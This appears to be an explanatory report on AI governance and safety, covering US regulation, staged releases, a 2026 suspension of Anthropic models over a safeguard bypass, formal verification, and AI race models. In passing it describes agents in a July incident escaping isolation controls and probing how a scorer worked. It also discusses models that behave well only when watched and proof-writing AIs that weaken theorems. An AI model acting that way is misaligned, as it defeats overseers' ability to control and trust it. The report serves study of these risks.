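The state laws might not last. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state-by-state regulation of AI, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. But *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that important parts of the plan had stalled by May. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs help from the courts or Congress.

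Members of Congress have worked on at least two versions of pre-emption, in which federal law replaces state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. One safety group said the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The other version came from Senate negotiators in September. It would override state laws too, but developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

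Federal pre-emption could weaken or strengthen regulation. Neither state can block a release, so a federal law that gave the government that power would be stricter on this point than the state laws it replaced. If Congress suspended the state laws for three years without replacing them, companies would have fewer duties at a time when AI is changing quickly.

### Testing models like aircraft

In June Amodei proposed a federal law modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them and can ground them afterwards. Models above some threshold of computing power would have to pass tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

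A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers. Private testers might be quicker to hire experts, but if developers choose and pay them, lenient testers will attract more business. Government inspectors would have to be skilled enough to notice that leniency. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism, and he limits the power to block models to the four areas so that officials cannot use it for unrelated reasons.

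The proposal does not specify how much risk is unacceptable, so officials would still have to choose a standard of proof. It also deals poorly with danger before release, because an unreleased model can threaten outsiders in a way that an aircraft in a hangar mostly does not. Amodei's November outline also covers internal training.

He compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people but are essential to the economy. He concedes that stronger systems might soon be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and might need harsher rules. Advocates of a ban would ask how regulators are supposed to recognise that point before a company passes it.

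### How staged deployment works

In a staged release, the developer first limits who can use the product, what they can do with it, or how much it can do without a person's approval. Somebody then monitors the results for failures. The developer widens access only if the results meet a criterion, and keeps a way to withdraw the product if later results are bad.

Staged release limits how many people get hurt while the developer is still learning. If a system fails 1% of the time, the first 100 uses will produce about one failure, while a million uses will produce about 10,000. Staging also reveals problems that tests miss, because customers use products in ways testers do not think of.

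The criterion for moving to the next stage should be fixed before the current stage begins. Otherwise a company that has promised its customers a product can always find a reason to treat the latest failure as an exception. The criterion should also specify how many failures are too many, because "after 1,000 users" only sets when the stage ends. How a developer can withdraw a model depends on where it runs. If customers send their requests to the developer's servers, the developer can disable the model for all of them, preferably with an older version ready to replace it.

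### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began a small staged deployment on 5 October 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

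Suppose that the physicians find no mistakes. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after 100 patients is

3/100 = 3%

and after 500 patients it is

3/500 = 0.6%

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. But after the first stage the AI could still be making a mistake with one patient in 33, which would mean about 12 wrong prescriptions in the next 400 patients. Those patients might already be using the cream by the time a physician noticed. If physicians find one mistake in the first 100 patients, the upper limit is about 4.7%.

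The stages are good at finding common errors and poor at finding rare ones.

| True error rate | Chance of an error in the first 100 patients | Chance of an error in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The bounds also assume that physicians catch every mistake. If they catch only half, the bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. A physician who reviews a prescription might agree with it and still be wrong, for instance because the patient's description was misleading. Reviewing a prescription also doesn't show how the patient's skin reacts a month later, so the pilot needs to follow up on patients as well as prescriptions. The first 500 patients might also be unusually young, healthy or comfortable with technology.

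The weekly sample could gradually improve the estimate. If physicians checked 50 prescriptions a week, for example, and found no errors, they would need 60 weeks to reach 3,000 cases and lower the bound to 0.1%.

Even so, the pilot is not reckless, because acne creams rarely do serious harm, patients can stop using them, and human doctors make mistakes too. The same schedule would be far too loose for chemotherapy. If a harm is 1,000 times as bad and so must be 1,000 times as rare, testers need 1,000 times as many clean cases, or 500,000 patients instead of Utah's 500. For the catastrophes that most worry advocates of a ban, gathering evidence in proportion to the stakes would soon take more trials than anyone could run.

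### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. CFR described the model as capable of finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

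On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Such a safeguard lets a company offer most of a model's abilities widely while restricting a few dangerous ones, so the safety of the release depends on how well the safeguard works.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic still disabled both models for every customer,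 presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, as Cyber Security News reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found abilities similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. The tiers did not stop OpenAI from running one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the internal test that led to the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models OpenAI named as part of that test.

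### Stopping a model already in use

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 quickly, even after its release, because customers used it through Anthropic's servers and the department had to persuade or compel only one American company. Older Anthropic models remained available, so the suspension was less disruptive than a complete shutdown would have been.

A government may have the practical power to stop a model but lack a good procedure for doing so. Cyber Security News reports that the order relied on a law about emerging technologies and a regulation about exports to foreign military intelligence, and that the department had never used that part of the law against a commercial AI model. The legal publication Just Security, in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), called the order's breadth unprecedented. The government published neither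 the order nor its reasons.

This left other companies guessing about what would get their own models suspended. Anthropic said other models had the same weakness, and some observers suspected the government had singled the company out, since the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was right about the weakness, in which case suspending two models did little for security, or wrong, in which case 18 days may have been too short.

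In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Senate draft's right to challenge a decision in court would be a start toward such a process. Just Security expected that, without broader safety rules, the department might have to keep issuing private orders one at a time.

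The order also did less than a halt would. According to published accounts, it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training their successors.

### Harms that staging does not catch

Staged release works best when failures are frequent enough to appear in a small group, visible to monitors, and reversible. Utah's pilot mostly meets these conditions. Misuse by criminals and terrorists does not, because the first stage usually excludes them. Anthropic chose the organisations that received Mythos Preview, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence of what a hostile stranger would do with it. Developers need skilled attackers to test the safeguards before access is widened, because complaints from trusted customers won't reveal the problem.

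Staged release can also fail if a model recognises when people are watching it. In Utah, supervision decreases as trust in the system grows. A model that behaved well only under close supervision would pass the early stages and cause trouble in the later ones, when fewer people were checking. Surprise inspections would help, but only if the model couldn't distinguish them from ordinary use.

Some harms happen before the first stage of release begins, as the July attack showed. A company can train a model, use it to write code and let it help build the next one without releasing it to any customers. Embedded evaluators and a wait before internal use would address this more directly than staged release.

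General laws can also apply to what happens inside a company. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If Bonta wins, the ruling will give companies a much stronger reason to be careful than a $1 million fine would. But he filed the suit four months after the attack, and a court can do little about harm that can't be undone or that nobody survives.

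A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. It can first offer the model on its own servers for a few months, and should learn something from doing so, but a good record with safeguards in place doesn't show that publication is safe, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. The developer would need to test the model without its safeguards, and with the kinds of further training that a malicious user might try. It would also need stronger evidence of safety than for a release it could reverse.

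## Whether an AI system can be proved reliable

Tests and staged releases reveal failures only in situations that somebody has tried. A mathematical proof can also cover untried situations, so it is the only kind of evidence that could meet a demand for absolute reliability. None of the main proposals for a halt requires a proof, but some prominent researchers think developers of powerful AI should have to provide one. In 2026 AI also made proofs much easier to write.

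The value of a proof depends on what it proves. Supporters and critics of provable safety have both argued about one example, a machine that makes DNA to order and must refuse any sequence on a list of dangerous ones.

### Proving a small program correct

Biologists write DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Say that a customer orders a string of n letters, and that the list contains one banned string of m letters. The machine's control program compares the banned string with every stretch of the order, starting at position 0:

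```
i = 0
while i + m ≤ n:
    if the m letters starting at position i match the banned string:
        refuse the order and stop
    i = i + 1
make the DNA
```

To verify this program, engineers must prove that it meets its specification, which is that the machine never makes an order containing the banned string. The hard part is the loop, which can run any number of times. Engineers deal with it by finding a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. In this program the invariant is "no copy of the banned string starts before position i", and the proof goes as follows:

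1. At the start i is 0. Nothing starts before position 0, so the invariant is true.
2. On each pass, the letters at position i either match the banned string or they don't. If they match, the machine refuses the order. If they don't, no copy starts at i, so the invariant is still true after the program adds one to i.
3. The loop ends when i + m is greater than n. A copy that started at i or later would run off the end of the order, and the invariant excludes any earlier copy. The order therefore contains no copy, and the machine can make it.

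The program always finishes, because i grows with each pass and the order has a fixed length. Engineers can repeat the check for every string on the list.

There are 4²⁰⁰ possible orders of 200 letters, more than 10¹²⁰, so nobody could test them all. The proof covers every order of every length.

Professional tools work much the same way. In Dafny, a programming language for verified software, the programmer supplies the code, the specification and hints such as loop invariants, and an automatic solver fills in the remaining steps of the proof. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), most developers have never learned to write such hints. Proofs can also be much longer than the programs they verify. CompCert, a verified compiler, translates source code into processor instructions, and its proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

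The proof about the DNA machine has no gaps, but it guarantees little because the specification covers only exact copies of listed strings. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so a sequence could be as dangerous as one on the list without matching it. The proof also assumes that the processor runs the program as written and that nobody has altered the list.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

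Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this method to AI systems that act in the world. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Their design has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. For a more ambitious DNA machine, it would describe how molecular structures cause disease.
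- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require the risk that somebody could use a sequence to make a pathogen or toxin to stay below a set limit.
- The verifier checks that the AI's output meets the specification, provided that the world model is correct.

The DNA machine would make only sequences the verifier approved. The AI that designs them could then be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each design without examining the network.

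Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. A standard set of tests, like those developers now run on frontier models, is at level 2. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. They also rank world models, and the highest level has no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The proof about exact copies is of that kind, since it is true whatever the facts of biology are.

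Any other guarantee depends on the world model. In a simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues assume that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps according to the model, the chance that it really stays safe is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each DNA order counts as a step and ε is one in a million, the machine has at least a 99.9% chance of getting through 1,000 orders safely, but the guaranteed chance for a million orders is only about 37%. To keep the risk over 1,000 orders below one in a million, ε would have to be about one in a billion.

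Somebody must therefore justify a very small ε. If the only evidence for the world model were a series of experiments without failures, the rule of three would apply again, and supporting an ε of one in a billion would take about three billion experiments. The design helps most where the world model rests on much older and broader evidence, as the physics of a bridge does. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade.

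They also want monitors that watch, while the system runs, for signs that the world model is wrong. If a monitor found such signs, the DNA machine could stop, but a self-driving car cannot safely switch off its controller in traffic, so it would need a trustworthy backup system.

### An adversary cleverer than the testers

The rule of three fails against an attacker who searches for the one input that works. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only proof can deal with such an attacker if it is more intelligent than the people defending against it. A superintelligent system may find a flaw that human testers missed, but however intelligent it is, it can't prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.

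People would not have to match an AI's intelligence to check its proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark says that a complete proof checker for one formal language takes only 350 lines of Python. People could therefore rely on a proof written by an AI they did not trust, because a small, trusted program could check each step.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build such checks into equipment. Advanced chips would run only software with a proof that it met the chips' safety rules. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus and then hire a laboratory to make it. The design software would have to prove that the virus was harmless before producing a design, and the DNA machine would have to do the same before making anything.

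They consider the inner workings of large neural networks "far too messy" for engineers to verify. Instead, an AI would learn a task, and researchers would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark and Ziming Liu tried this with addition. They trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic tool to turn what it had learned into a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly.

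Addition is an easy case because people already knew how to program it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of extraction among its research priorities, but notes that a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket could not write down how they recognise their own mother. Many of the tasks people want frontier models to do are more like recognising a face.

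In his talk, Tegmark proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless its developers can at least put a numerical bound on its risks. Nobody can currently give a convincing bound for a general-purpose model, so his rule would work as a ban until researchers found such a bound.

His argument about intelligence is correct, but a clever adversary can break one of a theorem's assumptions instead of refuting the theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already compromised formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. The proofs covered the software and assumed that the memory chips worked. Tegmark and Omohundro would verify the hardware as well, including its ability to detect tampering. This would leave an attacker fewer assumptions to break, but some would always remain.

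### The dispute over world models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, uses and likes formal methods but thinks their supporters overstate what they can do for AI. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that even a small model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle. The three-part design partly avoids this problem by checking outputs. He replies that this only moves the difficulty, because someone must then convince him that the world model is accurate. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which dangers to expect and why.

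He considers DNA an especially bad case. He says proving a sequence safe for humans would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material already in the human body does. He also doubts that explicit code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Andrew Dickson objected more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He added that no one had produced comparable proofs about the real world.

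In a comment on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro accepted that the slow adoption of formal methods was some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expected AI to remove many of them. In his view, the known laws of physics already describe everything in ordinary human experience, and engineers can base their models on them. This approach is of little help with DNA because, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

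Another commenter on the essay argued that engineers can prove their own program resists attack because they know what it is supposed to do. But to prove that it is no threat to anything else, they would have to describe everything else. A database on the internet might have an undiscovered bug that a series of innocent-looking requests would trigger, and no specification could include a bug nobody knows about. The commenter compared proving that a program is harmless to proving that a piece of DNA is harmless, which is much harder because people understand biology far less well than databases.

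Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They gave three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the final guarantee appropriately weaker. This is true, but for DNA the guarantee might become too weak to be useful.
- An AI that is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves. A model could be good enough for the attacker and not for the verifier.
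- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best reply. Regulators can dispute a written assumption, whereas a developer's unstated confidence gives them nothing to examine. It is an argument for better safety assessments, though, and doesn't show that anyone can achieve a guarantee.

A later post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. It defends the approach for AI systems that are so good at exploiting human psychology that people can't safely deal with them directly. A commenter on the post asked how anyone would model human psychology well enough for that.

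The usual technique is a sound over-approximation, a model that includes everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling a person as someone who might behave in any of a set of ways, and proving that the system is safe in each case. A wider set makes the proof more trustworthy but lets the AI do less. If the model allows that a person might react to any message by doing something terrible, the verifier must block every message. A DNA machine that refused all orders would likewise be safe but useless. Another commenter on the response thought it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, though a third defended using AI to make software more secure.

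The two sides disagree much less once it is clear which claim about the DNA machine they are discussing.

| What engineers would prove | What they would have to model | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The machine refuses exact copies of listed sequences | Its control program | Feasible now |
| Nobody can get around the refusal by tampering | The program, chips and sensors | Partly feasible, with assumptions about the hardware |
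| The machine never makes a sequence that could harm people | Human biology and all the ways people might use DNA | Nobody knows how to state it fully, let alone prove it |
| A general-purpose AI never helps anyone do harm with DNA | All of that, plus human behaviour and the AI | Further off still |

Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early projects. Hatfield-Dodds objects to the claim in the third row.

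### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some people argue that proofs of AI safety are mathematically impossible. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns non-trivial properties of what programs do, meaning properties that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

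For any program P, one can build a controller for the DNA machine that runs P and then makes a banned sequence if P finishes. This controller is safe only if P runs for ever. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every controller could therefore determine whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no algorithm can judge the safety of every controller.

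The theorem rules out a universal checker that always gives the right answer. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as the proof about the screening loop shows. A checker can also answer "don't know", and a regulator can refuse approval when it does. The regulator would then reject some safe programs but approve no unsafe ones. Omohundro's reply to people who bring up Turing's result is that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

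A theorem from 2025 is about AI systems that are allowed to answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

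They prove that no system can have all three. Let A be an AI that judges whether programs always finish, and let G be a program that runs A on G itself. If A answers that G always finishes, G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, it can't answer that G always finishes, because giving that answer would make it false. A must therefore give some other answer, and G stops. People who trust A can use this reasoning to prove that G always finishes, which A can never do, so A does not reason at human level. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers.

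An earlier version of the paper called the first property "safe" instead of "accurate", which made the theorem sound more alarming than it is. The theorem doesn't concern harm, and it requires the AI to match humans on every problem, including puzzles about the AI's own answers. A model that was always right, that everyone trusted and that failed only on such puzzles would satisfy almost anybody who wants reliable AI. The DNA screener doesn't need human-level reasoning, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser versions of the three properties could be compatible and still useful.

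*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contains the result most relevant to recursive self-improvement, applying Rice's theorem to systems that change themselves. People may be able to verify a system at one moment, but no algorithm can certify in advance, for every self-modifying system, that its next change will preserve the property they verified. Asking a second general AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because someone would have to verify the supervisor too.

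Here too, the theorem allows a stricter rule, under which a system would adopt a change only if it came with a proof that the new version would still be safe. The system would miss some harmless improvements, which could be a serious disadvantage against rivals that accepted them all. The larger practical problem is that a company that uses its last model to help train the next has no proof that either is safe.

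Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, reviewed many theorems of this kind. They concluded that those based on logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, and that some were too specific, or relied on too many hidden assumptions, to apply widely. The theorems are a good reason to reject any promise of a perfect checker for arbitrary AI, but not to give up on proofs about systems that engineers design with proof in mind.

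### Much cheaper proofs

When Tegmark and Omohundro published their plan in 2023, they thought the two hard steps were writing code that met a specification and proving that it did. The usual example of this difficulty was seL4, the verified core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

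In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this. Language models sometimes produce confident nonsense, but that matters little in a formal proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again.

Mathematics provided an example in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Working largely on its own, Claude wrote 13 million lines in the formal language Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. By comparison, the landmark 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

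The most direct evidence about software is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). It describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), about 900 times as many as seL4's.

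The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input would cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points to the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

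The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. In the widely used library libexpat, for example, certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

Most of the new proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input. They show only that programs don't crash or misuse memory, so a program could pass and still give wrong answers. The new guarantees also assume a particular model of the processor and operating system. Even so, AI can now produce in bulk a kind of proof that used to take experts years.

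These proofs cover other people's software, and nobody has a comparable proof about Claude, the model that wrote them. Better software could still make AI safer, for instance by removing flaws that an AI might use to escape. The agents in the July incident got around the controls meant to isolate them, and verifying isolation software is much more realistic than verifying the agents' intentions.

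Britain's main programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, now has a similar emphasis. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, is spending £59 million on it. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control. Some work on certifying AI itself continues, including an Oxford project on agents that act in the world, but several of the theoretical projects have closed. The programme's open funding is for cybersecurity.

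### Proving the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more, because an easy proof of the wrong property is no more useful than a hard one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has now moved to writing specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells such work and so has a commercial interest in the claim, but their evidence is persuasive.

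In the simplest example, researchers gave a faulty piece of algebra, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", to an AI that translates mathematics into formal language. The correct answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The AI added the assumption that x is a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the false statement became provable, and a proof checker would have accepted the proof.

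Someone could make a similar mistake with the DNA machine. A theorem might state that the machine never makes a banned sequence when the order is shorter than every sequence on the list. The proof would be valid but useless, because an order that short has no room for a banned sequence, whichever machine fills it.

These mistakes are common when AI writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics passed the computer's basic checks 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. In another test, leading models described real software systems in a formal language, scoring almost 100% for grammar but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe a program called Etcd, it more or less reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. This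 description passed every check but contained little about Etcd itself.

An AI rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the theorem instead of fixing the program. The agents attempted the same kind of cheating in July, when they tried to learn how the scorer worked. Keeping the specification under human control, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would help prevent this.

People often haven't written down what they want from ordinary software either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the implicit rules of how a program should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that a program never crashes would not reveal them.

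Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes reducing the work by writing one specification generator for a whole class of tasks, instead of a new specification for each program. People would check the generator once, and AI could then complete any number of tasks of that class without further human review. This suits jobs such as translating programs from one language to another, where the original program determines what the translation should do, but there is no equivalent reference for what counts as harmful advice.

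Specification is probably becoming the main bottleneck in verifying conventional software, but it is only one of several for frontier models. Even with a perfect definition of harm, engineers would still need a good enough world model and a way to prove properties of a network with billions of parameters.

### One failure in a billion hours

If nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, regulators could set a numerical limit on failures instead. The best-known limit is in aviation, where regulators want each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

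They derived this number from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That made one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, and divided the risk equally among them:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

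The target therefore reflects how much risk people already tolerated from flying. AI has no equivalent record of catastrophes to derive a target from, so somebody would have to set it more directly.

Checking that a system meets such a number would be harder than choosing the number. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no realistic amount of testing could show that software fails less than once per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the program, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

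AI developers can test many more copies of a model than an aircraft manufacturer can test aircraft. A million copies would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. The expense might be tolerable for a very dangerous model, but the hours would be evidence of reliability only if the tests resembled real use and the model behaved the same way when it recognised a test. Attackers would remain a problem however long the tests ran.

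Engineers can avoid testing hardware for billions of hours by using redundant parts. If each of three independent sensors fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli warned against applying this calculation to software. Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, and even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the programs fail independently would take about as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

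Dalrymple and colleagues mention using several AI models together to detect malicious requests, and the same warning applies. Suppose that each of three models misses one malicious request in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss about one in a billion. But if just 1% of the requests that one model misses also get past the other two, all three will miss at least one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as many. Models trained on similar data could easily share that many weaknesses, and an attacker would look for them.

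Aviation regulators generally judge software by how it was developed rather than by a measured failure rate, and they require a more demanding process when failure would be more dangerous. For the most critical programs, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and show that the code does nothing else. Developers of frontier models cannot do this, because a model's refusal of a dangerous request comes from billions of weights that nobody wrote, not from particular lines of code. A regulator who applied aviation's reliability target to AI would have neither the tests to confirm that a model met it nor the development process that makes the target credible for aircraft.

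## Whether competing companies and states would hold to a halt

A halt would have to last until an AI system met whatever standard of reliability was set. Many opponents expect it to collapse long before then, because each company and each country would gain by carrying on while the others stopped. If these opponents are right, even rivals who all fear the same disaster would race towards it. But whether rivals would do so depends on how bad and how likely they think the disaster would be.

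### Two kinds of race

Suppose two countries can each pause or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing lets it win if its rival pauses and avoid defeat if its rival races. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the position of the AI companies this way.

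In a trust game, also called a coordination game, each country would most like both to pause, and would race only if it expected the other to. Both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each country believes about the other.

In a trust game, a country will stop if it has good evidence that its rival has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence makes cheating more tempting, so an agreement also needs penalties large enough to make stopping the better choice.

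Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The paper showed how competitors skimp on safety to get ahead, and how knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. Other researchers have since argued that the race is a trust game, because a great-power war or a loss of control over AI would ruin the winner too.

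### A model in which pausing can pay

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that can produce either game. Two states compete to develop superintelligence, and each chooses once between pausing and racing. Five quantities determine what they should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead. It is zero when they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much the loser loses. If W is 1 the winner takes everything, and if W is 0 the loser does just as well.
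- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how much luck affects who wins.
- Safety, s, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

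If a state's own safety level is s₁ and its rival's is s₂, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

The first bracket covers a win, which is either safe or catastrophic. The second covers a loss, in which the state either gets whatever the winner leaves it or suffers the same catastrophe as the winner.

Take two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to

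1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)) ≈ 82%

and the state that paused is left with 18%.

Suppose first that the rival pauses. A state that also pauses has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If it races instead, it gets

0.8176 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.6949 − 0.1226C

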